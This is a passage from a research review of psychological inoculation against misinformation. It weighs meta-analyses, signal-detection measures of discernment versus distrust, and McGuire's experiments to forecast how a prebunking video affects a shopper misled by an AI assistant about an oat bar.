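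A more recent preprint, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, pools 40 studies from 2020 to 2024 with 85,373 participants. It found that inoculation reduced the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and willingness to share it by 0.23. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share many trials, so the agreement between 0.35 and the earlier 0.36 is limited reassurance. If the published trials overstate the effect, both reviews will overstate it too.

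### Errors in the 2023 meta-analysis

In August 2025, the journal that published the meta-analysis printed a letter by Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. They had checked the meta-analysis's data against the original studies and concluded that at least 11 of the 31 studies behind the figure of 0.36 should not have been included. Eight measured something other than the credibility of misinformation, and three reported only a combined score for true and false items. Together, these 11 studies carried 35.7% of the weight in the average.

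They also found that six sets of data came from the wrong experimental groups. For three studies, Lu and colleagues had used implausible sample sizes, which distorted both the effects and the weight each study received. They had also classified inoculations as active or passive by their medium, counting videos as active even though viewers don't produce counterarguments. This put at least nine large studies in the wrong category, so the meta-analysis can't show whether games work better than texts.

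The closest thing to a reply, *Correction* (2025), had appeared 15 days earlier. In it, Lu, Hu and colleagues amended their description of the method. They state that they accepted some studies without random assignment, and that removing one such study made little difference. They also state that they counted combined scores for true and false items as measures of misinformation credibility, but Loughnan and colleagues object to the practice itself. Where a study gave only its total sample size, Lu and colleagues had split it equally between the groups. The notice gives no new averages and does not mention the data from the wrong groups.

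Loughnan and colleagues list the errors without recalculating the average, so their letter doesn't show whether a corrected figure would be higher or lower. But with over a third of its weight in dispute, the average is a poor basis for a forecast. The problem also affects the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, in which van der Linden and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that inoculation strengthens resistance and improves discernment. The statement also draws on individual trials, so its conclusion that inoculation can work has other support, but it does not independently confirm the average.

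| Estimate | Effect (d) | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Banas and Rains, resistance to a persuasive message | 0.43 | Older experiments, usually on the issue of the inoculation |
| Lu and colleagues, all topics | 0.36 | Over a third of the weight is in dispute |
| *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* | 0.35 | Probably shares many trials with the 2023 review |
| Appel and colleagues, two versions of a game | 0.29 and 0.33 | One game, with ratings straight afterwards |
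| Lu and colleagues, health only | 0.28 | Nine studies from the disputed data |
| Lu and colleagues, adjusted for missing studies | 0.14 | Disputed data and a rough adjustment |

The most defensible effect size is about 0.3, from the *Bad Vaxx* trials. The health average of 0.28 is similar but adds little support, given the state of the data. The adjusted estimate suggests that the general figure might be as low as 0.14. But the 0.3 measures how manipulative people find a post, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, dispute that such games make people better at judging truth.

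Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2026) have since reviewed studies of the games and videos themselves in *An Analysis of Studies Testing Digital Interventions to Inoculate Against Misinformation*. They describe the field as applying recent extensions of inoculation theory in novel ways. Media Education Lab's announcement of a talk on the review, *Assessing the Evidence for Digital Interventions to Inoculate against Misinformation* (2025), calls these interventions promising and empirically supported, but says it is unclear whether they are effective as psychological inoculation. A game could improve ratings by teaching players what to look for without motivating them to resist. A forecaster would then have less reason to expect it to help against an argument that looks different from the examples.

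### When nobody asks for a rating

A rating task tells participants which item to consider and what to look for. If they have just watched a video about manipulation and are then asked how manipulative a post is, they hardly need to remember to apply the lesson. The shopper gets no such cue, so she would have to notice for herself that the assistant's praise of the oats is the kind of thing the video described. Most trials therefore combine the video with a question that prompts participants to use it, and the effect may depend on both.

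Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) left out the question in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. In four preregistered experiments, 3,832 participants used a simulated social media feed as they normally would. Partway through, they watched either the 90-second video on emotional language or an unrelated one about bananas, freezer burn or curling. The researchers recorded which posts participants liked and shared, and how long each post stayed on the screen.

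Two of the experiments used real tweets, and the video had no meaningful effect on how people responded to emotional ones. A third used posts that researchers had written to illustrate five manipulation techniques, and the video did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative ones. The video reduced such sharing only in the fourth experiment, where every manipulative post after the video used emotional language and all the other posts were neutral. Even then, the effect size was 0.16, and likes did not change.

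The results with real tweets are weaker evidence than they appear, because a tweet can be both emotional and honest. A viewer who understood the video had no particular reason to avoid sharing news of a real disaster. The experiment with five techniques is stronger evidence, because the same kind of emotional post did produce an effect once the other techniques were removed. Wang and colleagues think the unrelated content made it harder for people to apply what they had learned.

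The researchers did not ask participants what they believed. The typical participant shared one post or none, so many people could have doubted a post without any change in their recorded sharing. An earlier study, *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), was more encouraging. Inoculation reduced how often people liked and shared misinformation in a simulated social media setting. Wang and colleagues point out that some simulations show one post at a time on a static screen, which makes it obvious what the viewer should be assessing.

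A chat with an assistant shares features with both situations. The shopper has asked one question and is reading one answer, so she has much less to distract her than in a feed. But nothing suggests that the answer might be manipulative, and she may see the assistant as a source of help in judging the wrapper's claims. The planned test asks her to rate the bar, which will make her think about its healthiness without reminding her of the video. The video's effect in the test is likely to be smaller than in trials that ask directly about manipulation, but it could still be larger than in the shop, where nobody asks for a rating.

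### Campaigns on real platforms

In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed 375,597 UK Instagram users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video advertisement that warned about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, they used a one-question poll to ask users to identify the technique in another headline. Of those who had watched the video, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of a control group, a difference of 21 percentage points. Five months later the difference was 22 points.

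But the two groups were not alike. Instagram's advertising system does not allow true random assignment, so the researchers used birth months to form the control group. In the group shown the video, they polled only users who had watched at least half of it. These were about 12% of the people the advertisement reached, and presumably the more interested ones. Fewer than 1% of the users polled in each group responded, with 403 answers from each.

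The question also offered only two answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma", so guessing would give 50%. The control group scored below that, which suggests that many users misunderstood the terms or that the headline led them towards the wrong answer. A video on fearmongering might help people pick the right label without making them harder to mislead. The researchers acknowledge that identifying a technique is only a first step in resisting it, and that they have no data on whether users found the content credible.

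The five-month result does not necessarily show that the lesson lasted, either, because the researchers do not know whether the same people answered both polls. We would also expect the gap to stay at 21 or 22 points for five months if attentive users were better at the question all along. An earlier YouTube campaign, which did randomise viewers, raised recognition by about 5% to 10% within 24 hours. If the Instagram campaign caused the whole difference, but only among the 12% who watched, the average gain among everyone reached would be under 3 percentage points.

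*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* reports two preregistered campaigns on Twitter, now X, that tried to measure behaviour instead of recognition. The researchers listed 967,640 users and targeted them with either a 30-second inoculation video or a control video. Users' posts and retweets showed no meaningful improvement. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both groups.

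These results provide almost no evidence about whether the video works. The platform matched advertisements to users so loosely that at most about 7.5% of the people on the lists could have seen a video, and the researchers could not tell which ones. If the video had an effect of 0.16 on those who saw it, the average effect across everyone on the lists would be about 0.01. An effect that small would be very hard to detect amid the ordinary variation in what people post. Some analyses gave statistically significant results, but these changed in size and direction when the researchers compared hours instead of days.

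Sharing is a poor guide to what will happen in the planned oat-bar test. People share posts out of habit, to support their side or because something is funny, and much of this has little to do with belief. The shopper in the test also has no audience. However, the Twitter studies show how much an effect shrinks when most of the people the inoculation is meant for never see it. Everyone in the inoculated group of the oat-bar test watches the whole video, so a forecast for that test would overstate the benefit of offering the same video to all users of an assistant.

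### How quickly protection fades

Most trials measure the effect immediately, but a shopper may ask about an oat bar weeks after watching a video. Lu and colleagues grouped their studies by the length of the delay. The average effect on credibility was 0.37 immediately afterwards (24 studies), 0.43 after one week (four studies) and 0.19 after two weeks or more (three studies). Different people took part in each group of studies. The rise after a week is probably chance, and the later drop to about half the immediate effect is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

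Experiments that follow the same people over time give better evidence, and they suggest that testing helps the effect last. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a 2025 review, describes work by Maertens and colleagues (2021) on the *Bad News* game. Players who took regular tests kept their improved ability to recognise misinformation. Without those tests, the improvement faded to nothing over two months. A follow-up test makes people recall and practise the lesson, so a trial that measures the effect every week also prolongs it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that even a single test straight after the inoculation makes it more effective.

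This helps explain why estimates of how long a video's effect lasts differ so much. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* cites an experiment in which the effect of the emotional-language video decayed within 48 hours. But *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that texts and videos could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games faded faster.

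It is also unsettled whether texts or games work better. Appel and colleagues mention a direct comparison in which a game and a set of infographics had similar effects at first, but only the game still had a significant effect a week later. How well people remember the lesson may matter more than its form. The Instagram researchers, drawing on the work of Maertens's group, argue that the effects of short inoculations last longer when they cover a single technique rather than several, because they are easier to remember. If so, the oat-bar video has an advantage, since it covers only cherry-picking.

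A booster is a later reminder or repetition of the inoculation. In one experiment by Maertens and colleagues, participants read an inoculation text and took a test the same day, 10 days later or 30 days later, and some received a booster on day 10. Across their experiments, boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the inoculation's effect fade more slowly. According to the consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues, effects lasted at least a week without reminders and could last three months or more with brief ones. An assistant could in principle show such a reminder whenever someone asks about food, although the reminder would also act as a fresh warning at the moment of reading.

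### A range to start from

For someone who rates a misleading message immediately after an inoculation, the effect is plausibly between 0.15 and 0.35 standard deviations, and most likely 0.25. The upper end comes from the *Bad Vaxx* trials and the unadjusted averages, and the lower end from the average adjusted for missing studies. The most likely value is slightly below the *Bad Vaxx* result because the outcome for the oat bar is belief, whereas those trials measured whether people found posts manipulative.

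A month later, without boosters or tests in between, the plausible range for the effect size is 0 to 0.2, with 0.1 as the most likely value. The range includes zero because a video's effect decayed within two days in one experiment. The upper end is close to the 0.19 that Lu and colleagues found after two weeks or more, and allows for the texts and videos that still worked after a month.

Both ranges are judgements, and they assume that someone asks for a rating. For people who receive no prompt, the best available figure is 0.16, from Wang and colleagues' most favourable experiment. Their other three experiments give no reason to expect any effect on sharing.

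If belief shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier example, the immediate range is about 4 to 9 points on the shopper's scale, and the range after a month is 0 to 5. The oat-bar test is one day after the video, with no quiz in between, so its effect should lie between the immediate and one-month values. An effect of 0.2 is reasonable for that delay, which leaves the forecast at 5 points before any correction for the assistant and its message.

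## Separating better judgement from general distrust

The 5-point forecast covers only a false answer, so it could come true whether the video improved shoppers' judgement or just made them distrust the assistant. A forecaster needs to know how much of the effect comes from distrust, because distrust harms shoppers whenever the assistant is right.

### Discernment and the cut-off

Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish better judgement from distrust. The theory emerged from studies of radar operators in the Second World War, according to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator can catch more enemy planes by getting better at telling planes from static, or simply by labelling more blips as planes.

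Applied to claims, the theory assumes that each claim feels true to a person to some degree. True claims feel truer on average, but some false claims feel truer than some true ones. The person accepts any claim that feels truer than some cut-off. Her discernment is the distance between the average for true claims and the average for false ones, and her response bias depends on where she puts the cut-off. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies the theory to health claims and treats accepting a false claim as a "false alarm" that can come from poor discernment or from a readiness to believe.

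Two formulas estimate these quantities from the shares of true and false claims that a person accepts:

d′ = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)

c = −½ × [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 70% into 0.524 and 40% into −0.253. A higher d′ means better discernment. The criterion, c, is positive when a person leans towards rejecting claims and negative when they lean towards accepting them.

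Suppose a user accepts 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Her d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78. Two hypothetical treatments each cut her acceptance of false claims to 30%.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After treatment A | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After treatment B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

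If one treatment only makes users more distrustful and another improves their judgement, a trial that shows them only false claims would score both as equally effective.

The criterion, c, also rose after treatment B, although she accepted as many true claims as before. A rise in c therefore does not prove that a treatment reduced trust in true claims, so a forecaster should directly measure how often people accept them.

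Many trials measure discernment more simply, by subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true ones. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) argues that this difference still mixes discernment with response bias. The problem could be serious when users trust the assistant. A user with a d′ of 0.78 who accepts 95% of its true answers would also accept about 81% of its false ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. If she became more distrustful and accepted 70% of the true answers and 40% of the false ones, the gap would grow to 30 points without any improvement in her judgement.

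When people rate claims on a scale, researchers can avoid this by treating each point on the scale as a cut-off and plotting the share of true claims accepted against the share of false ones. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher rating than a random false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%. If how true the claims feel follows bell curves of equal width for true and false claims, a d′ of 0.78 corresponds to an AUC of 71%, and 1.05 to 77%. Calculating the AUC from the ratings does not require that assumption.

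### When most answers are right

Treatment A makes the user 10 percentage points less likely to accept a claim, whether it is true or false. In a test with 50 true and 50 false claims, she accepts 5 fewer of each, so she makes as many correct judgements as before. But if she consults an assistant that is right 95 times in 100, she accepts 9.5 fewer true answers and only 0.5 fewer false ones per 100, so she makes 9 fewer correct judgements.

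| | Correct judgements, 50 true and 50 false claims | Correct judgements, 95 true and 5 false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 65 | 69.5 |
| After treatment A | 65 | 60.5 |
| After treatment B | 70 | 70 |

With this assistant, treatment A is worthwhile only if accepting a false answer does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That could well be true for a pregnant woman asking about an acne drug. It seems less likely for a shopper asking about a snack, for whom trusting a false answer means eating some extra sugar. Rejecting a true claim can also do more harm than accepting a false one. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more damage than believing that 5G towers cause the disease. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* also disputes that gullibility is the main reason people hold inaccurate beliefs.

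The balance depends on the assumed figure of 95. If the assistant were right only 60 times in 100, the ratio would fall to 1.5 to 1. If a poisoned model gave the false narrative in 87 of 100 answers about junk food, treatment A would give up only 1.3 true answers to avoid 8.7 false ones. But the user would not know that the model was poisoned, and she would be just as distrustful of its answers on other subjects, which would still be normal.

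Seabrooke and colleagues similarly argue that because people see more true news stories than false ones, an intervention that spread scepticism would probably do harm overall if millions used it. Yet their test, which reused an earlier study's materials, had three false headlines for every true one. A participant who notices this mix has good reason to become suspicious, unlike a regular user of a reliable assistant, who has good reason to trust it.

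### The dispute over inoculation games

In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined this problem by reanalysing five papers on the inoculation games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* (which takes five minutes and covers COVID-19 misinformation). Participants had rated true and false news items before and after playing, and the original researchers had mostly compared average ratings. One paper had left out the ratings of true items.

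Four of the reanalysed experiments also had a control group that rated the same kinds of items without playing either game. The bias index below runs from −1 to 1, and a rise means people became more inclined to call items false or unreliable.

| Game and number of participants | AUC, players | AUC, control group | Change in bias, players | Change in bias, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 198 | 73% to 75% | 70% to 71% | +0.17 | +0.04 |
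| *Bad News*, 118 | 88% to 88% | 87% to 86% | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 110 | 74% to 77% | 71% to 71% | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| *Go Viral!*, 386 | 86% to 89% | 84% to 86% | +0.16 | +0.03 |

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games made people more sceptical without improving their discernment. The increase in scepticism is clear in all four experiments. Players also showed better discernment than the control group each time, but by only one to three percentage points. That is much less than the 6 points in treatment B, and trials of this size could easily fail to detect a difference that small. It is therefore safer to conclude that the games did not greatly improve discernment than that they did not improve it at all.

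Their largest data set, from 13,564 players of *Bad News*, is harder to interpret. AUC rose from 88% to 91%, and the bias index rose too, mainly because players accepted fewer false headlines. They accepted about as many true headlines as before, which resembles treatment B. But the test included only two true headlines, and players rated both near the top of the scale even before playing. Both covered widely reported events that people already knew about, so they are a poor test of whether the game makes players more distrustful in general.

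An Indian study of 1,002 people found a much larger improvement in discernment (d = 0.45), but all participants saw one set of headlines before playing *Bad News* and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half of them. Neither discernment nor bias changed significantly. They had no control group and acknowledge that they might have found an improvement with a larger sample, so their result is stronger evidence against an effect of 0.45 than against a small one.

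General warnings and advice can also reduce trust in true information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe an experiment in which a warning about misleading content on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines. As independent support for their conclusion about games, Stafford cites a survey experiment with 6,127 adults in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The researchers tested two versions each of fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false statements, but four also reduced belief in true ones; these effects had disappeared a week later. Results in Poland were similarly mixed, and those in Hong Kong were mostly not significant. None of the six was an inoculation, so Stafford is wrong to treat the experiment as a second test of the same method, but it does show that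 people can become more doubtful of true claims without playing a game about deception.

Researchers who develop inoculations responded by reanalysing a larger set of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They found that both games and videos consistently helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news, and that participants did not become more sceptical or more credulous overall.

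Stafford finds this persuasive but notes that all 33 experiments came from the researchers' own extended group. If the false items in those experiments shared unrealistically obvious signs of being false, pooling more experiments would not remove the problem. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a separate analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reached the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media-literacy training did not improve discernment but made people more inclined to judge information false. Paying participants was the only intervention that improved discernment without changing the criterion.

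Sample size may explain part of the disagreement, since an improvement of one or two percentage points could be detectable among 37,000 people but not among 150. It would not explain why only one analysis found more scepticism, which probably depends on the experiments and items each included. A forecaster should expect a small improvement in discernment and allow for some loss of trust in true answers.

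### Spotting manipulation and judging truth

The *Bad Vaxx* results suggested that recognising manipulation differs from judging truth. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* that much earlier work used invented messages that made no true or false claim. They ran five studies with 7,286 participants, using headlines based on actual news, both true and false, and varied whether each headline was emotionally manipulative.

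A video about emotional manipulation helped participants recognise it but did not make them better at judging what was true. It did when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether content is true. Stephan Lewandowsky co-wrote both the paper reporting this result and the analysis of 33 experiments, so the disagreement is not simply between supporters and critics of inoculation.

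The oat-bar video may do somewhat better, because cherry-picking is a more direct sign than emotional language that a message is misleading. An emotional headline can still be accurate, but an account that leaves out the main ingredient is likely to lead people to the wrong conclusion.

The combined treatment worked by increasing belief in true content, which is especially valuable when most answers are right. If it raised a user's acceptance of true answers from 70% to only 72%, she would accept 1.9 more of the 95 true answers, while Treatment B would lead her to accept 0.5 fewer false ones.

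### A briefing on persuasion

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people about manipulation without making them cynical. They sorted the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and to fear. Their full briefing covered how common each group is and which groups tend to occur together, gave participants practice on three claims, and reminded them that a claim can use a persuasion strategy and still be true.

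In October 2026 they reported an experiment in which 749 US adults received this briefing, one of three other briefings, or no briefing. Each participant rated how believable 7 true and 13 false claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, which makes this trial more relevant than most to an AI assistant.

The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant (d = 0.15). It raised AUC from 76% to 80%, a secondary result that only just reached significance (p = 0.047). Average belief in true claims was 5.08 to 5.09 in all five groups. Guo and colleagues could rule out a fall in this belief of 0.3 standard deviations or more, but the whole effect in the oat-bar forecast is smaller than that, at 0.2.

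The benefit was concentrated in claims on unfamiliar topics, where the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 points on familiar ones. The oat bar could count as either, because the shopper has never eaten it but has heard about oats and sugar all her life. Guo and colleagues asked about familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced the answers. A smaller share of people completed the two briefings that taught strategies (85%, compared with 92% for the others), so those who did may have been more motivated.

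When participants explained their ratings of false claims, they named one of the strategies 4.1% of the time after the full briefing and 1.3% of the time without any briefing. Briefed participants may have used the lesson without mentioning it, but few seem to have consciously searched each claim for the strategies.

Guo and colleagues also gave the briefing to GPT-4o-mini and told it to answer as US adults would. The gap widened by 1.29 points among these simulated adults, more than five times the increase among real people. Predictions of the oat-bar video's effect based on simulated shoppers could therefore be far too high.

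### The measure to forecast

A forecast about model answers should keep the belief shift after a false answer as its main outcome and measure discernment with AUC, calculated from ratings of both true and false answers. AUC prevents general distrust from counting as success but does not penalize it, so treatment A would leave AUC unchanged while the user lost 9.5 true answers. The forecast should therefore state the change in belief after true answers separately.

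For the oat-bar video, a reasonable forecast is an AUC increase of 2 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0 to 4. The controlled trials of games support a gain of 1 to 3 points, and the briefing by Guo and colleagues produced a gain of 4. Appel and colleagues found clearer gains with their vaccine game, but those gains were in distinguishing manipulative posts from other posts.

This allows a rough division of the 5-point effect between better judgement and general distrust. From a d′ of 0.78, a 2-point rise in AUC requires an increase in d′ of about 0.08. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 2 points on the shopper's scale. The other 3 points would be distrust, and would also appear after a true answer that a snack is healthy. At the ends of the AUC range, distrust would account for all 5 points or for less than 1.

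If the video had this effect on every answer from an assistant that is right 95 times in 100, then over 100 answers users would lose 285 points of belief in true answers (95 × 3) and 25 points in false ones (5 × 5). The video could therefore leave users worse informed even if the forecast for the oat bar were exactly right.

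## Checking whether the user has a belief to protect

McGuire developed inoculation to help people keep a sound belief when someone else tries to argue them out of it. The shopper has never eaten the oat bar and may have no opinion of it. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much inoculation's success depends on having a belief to defend.

### Attacks on toothbrushing

McGuire compared an unchallenged belief to a body raised in a germ-free environment, which looks healthy but has no defences. To test the idea, he needed cultural truisms, beliefs that almost everyone shares and almost nobody has heard disputed. In 1961 he and Papageorgis published an experiment on four health truisms, including the benefits of penicillin and of brushing teeth after every meal. Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, reports that up to 75% of the students tested gave such truisms the highest mark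 on a 15-point scale.

The experiment compared two ways of defending a truism. A supportive defence gives only reasons to believe it, while a refutational defence raises objections and answers them. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) describes both kinds of text for a truism about annual medical check-ups. One supportive text explained that check-ups catch illness early, when it is easier to cure. One refutational text raised the objection that check-ups would overload medical facilities, then rebutted it.

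Two days after the defence, students read a strong attack on the truism. It used the same arguments that the refutational defence had answered. Vinson gives the average belief scores:

| What students received | Belief in the truism (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| No defence and no attack | 12.62 |
| Attack only | 6.64 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.39 |
| Refutational defence, then attack | About 10.3 |

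The attack nearly halved students' belief in things they had never thought to question. The refutational defence prevented about 60% of the fall. The supportive defence had produced the highest scores before the attack, but it prevented only about an eighth of the fall, an effect that was not statistically significant. How strongly people agree with a health message just after reading it is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist an argument against it.

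Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the original experiment with 679 Dutch students, using one truism about antibiotics and another about investing in education. Students read either a defence of 700 to 800 words or nothing, rated the truisms, and read the attacks two to seven days later. Belief fell by 2.22 points without a defence, 2.40 after a supportive one and 1.40 after inoculation. Compared with no defence, inoculation reduced the fall by 37%, an effect of about 0.41 standard deviations. That is roughly half the effect they estimate for the original experiment, whose report lacked the statistics needed to calculate one.

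Even this figure may be too high. Students gave their first rating after the defence, when the inoculated group was already 0.22 points below the control group. That difference was not significant, but it left the inoculated group less room to fall. On final ratings alone, the advantage of inoculation was 0.60 points, or about 0.28 standard deviations. The researchers also excluded students who scored below 10 after the defence, which could have made the groups less comparable. When they analysed the truisms separately, inoculation clearly protected belief in the one about education, but for the one about antibiotics, its advantage over no treatment was small and not significant.

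The oat-bar test has a similar weakness, because shoppers don't rate the bar until after half of them have watched the video. If the video makes those shoppers doubt the wrapper, their first ratings will be lower and have more room to rise when the assistant praises the bar. Their belief shift could then look as large as the other group's even if they end up less misled. The forecaster should report how the groups differ in final ratings as well as in belief shift, and both comparisons are fair because shoppers are assigned to the groups at random.

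Truisms also go out of date. When Vinson tested the toothbrushing belief in 1978, only 20 of 80 completed scales had the top mark. In a pilot test by Fransen and colleagues, none of McGuire's original truisms reached the average of 13 that they required for a truism. A forecaster should measure what users believe about a food instead of assuming they all think it is unhealthy.

### Threat and practice

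McGuire thought that people defend truisms badly because they see no need to defend them and have never had to try. A refutational defence addresses both problems by raising objections to the belief and then answering them. The objections create threat by showing that the belief can be attacked, and the answers give people material and practice for refuting later arguments.

The best early evidence that threat helps people resist persuasion comes from adding threat to a defence that lacked it. In an experiment that Vinson describes, students who were forewarned of an attack ended with an average belief of 11.67, compared with 10.93 for those who were not. All of the benefit came from students with a supportive defence. In another experiment, reassurance beforehand weakened the supportive defence but not the refutational ones.

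The delay between defence and attack may also matter. In the experiment that included annual check-ups, McGuire gave 168 students the defences and attacks in a single session. Belief averaged 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence. Students who had already read answers to the arguments used in the attack averaged 12.16, but those who faced new arguments averaged 9.96, about the same as students with no defence. Earlier experiments, which left two days or a week between defence and attack, had found protection against new arguments too. McGuire suggested that people who realise their belief is vulnerable need time to find support for it. Supplying that support immediately, by adding a supportive defence to the refutation, raised belief after an attack with new arguments to about 11.5.

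This explanation gives little reason to expect the video to help the shopper with the oat bar. The test leaves a day between the video and the assistant's answer, but she can't spend it gathering arguments about the product because she doesn't yet know which one she will see.

The evidence for practice is weaker. Vinson reports that students who had read refutations produced slightly more and slightly better counterarguments, but neither difference was significant. These students did rate the attack's credibility lower, at about 45 out of 70 compared with 54 among undefended students. In the 1961 experiment with Papageorgis, reading a refutation protected belief better than writing one, with average belief scores of about 11.3 and 9.3 after the attack. Being given good arguments seems to have helped more than the effort of producing them, which is mildly encouraging for a video that viewers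 only watch.

Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, concludes that people need enough threat to start defending their belief, but that more threat does not bring more resistance. Researchers have also begun to distinguish apprehension from the motivation to defend a position, and motivation fits the theory better. Threat alone isn't enough, however. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) reports an experiment on New Year resolutions in which inoculation produced threat but did not protect people's attitudes, their confidence or their intention to keep the resolution.

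A shopper may not feel threatened. In *Inoculation hesitancy*, Johnson and Madsen (2024) asked 151 US adults to compare themselves with the average person. The participants thought they encountered misinformation less often (4.32 versus 4.95 on a 7-point scale) and were better at detecting it. Someone with that attitude could watch a video about cherry-picking and conclude that other people need it.

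The video also isn't tied to any particular belief. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, a 2026 article, distinguishes inoculation from literacy training by the presence of threat, and by that standard the video may be closer to literacy training. Fransen and colleagues make a related objection to technique-based methods in general. McGuire's defences strengthened a belief about the topic under attack, which a lesson on manipulation does not do.

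### Undecided people

Pryor and Steinfatt tested whether inoculation requires a firmly held belief by choosing statements that students accepted to different degrees. According to Vinson, they compared a supportive defence, a refutation of the arguments in the later attack, and a refutation of different arguments. The attack came either immediately or seven days later.

For statements students were unsure about, refuting the same arguments gave complete protection at both times. Refuting different arguments worked only immediately, and the supportive defence did not work. For the statements students accepted most strongly, all three defences gave complete protection. Pryor argued that these beliefs were no longer truisms because students already knew arguments on both sides, so even simple support was useful to them.

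Vinson's own experiment shows why "protection" is a doubtful word when people are undecided. He gave 120 students statements about toothbrushing and about how many traffic accidents result from vehicle failure. Their average rating on accidents was close to the middle of the scale. On that topic, students who read a refutation and then a supportive defence were more convinced after the attack than students who had read neither defence nor attack. The defence must have persuaded them of something they had not believed before. Each condition had only 15 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

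A larger experiment by Wood in 2007 points the same way. *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) reports that Wood divided 558 people into supporters, neutrals and opponents of agricultural biotechnology. The inoculation raised and refuted three arguments about inadequate testing, health risks and environmental risks. After a later attack, inoculated people in every group had more favourable attitudes than the controls, with standardised effects of 0.22 for supporters, 0.18 for neutrals and 0.19 for opponents.

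These results suggest that an inoculation can move people towards a position they don't already agree with. But unlike viewers of the cherry-picking video, Wood's participants read a message about the same subject as the attack.

### People who are already misled

Inoculating people who already hold the false belief is called therapeutic inoculation. Compton (2020), in *Prophylactic Versus Therapeutic Inoculation Treatments for Resistance to Influence*, contrasts it with the usual preventive form. Therapeutic inoculation has to change the existing belief and then protect the new one. Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, call it a reactive approach.

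Therapeutic inoculation cannot work in quite the same way as preventive inoculation, in which the objections are threatening and the refutations reassuring. Compton points out that someone who holds the opposing view would probably experience the reverse, since the objections support her view and the refutations attack it. Critics could therefore call therapeutic inoculation ordinary persuasion with arguments from both sides. Compton and van der Linden acknowledge this argument in their review but defend the term by comparing the treatment to vaccines that treat an existing illness. For a forecast, the name matters less than whether the treatment lowers a false belief and keeps it low. Wood's result for opponents is good evidence that the treatment can change attitudes, but it does not separate the initial persuasion from later resistance.

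The evidence is less clear on how much is lost by waiting until someone has read the falsehood. In experiments described in the same review, Jolley and Douglas showed British parents conspiracy theories about vaccines. Reading counterarguments beforehand improved parents' intention to vaccinate an imagined child (p = 0.003), but reading them afterwards did not significantly improve it (p = 0.164). This does not establish that the earlier correction was better, because the difference between a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not itself be significant. In McGuire's single-session experiment, refuting the attack's arguments worked as well afterwards as before, with average beliefs of 12.31 and 12.16.

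Compton and colleagues describe a trial in which young women with favourable views of the HPV vaccine read an inoculation message and, a week later, an attack on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness. They kept more favourable attitudes than the control group, and a message about vaccines in general worked as well as one about HPV. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, applied inoculation to a controversial marketing issue. Every defence tested increased resistance, and refutational defences were more effective than supportive ones.

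| Subject | When people read the correction | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
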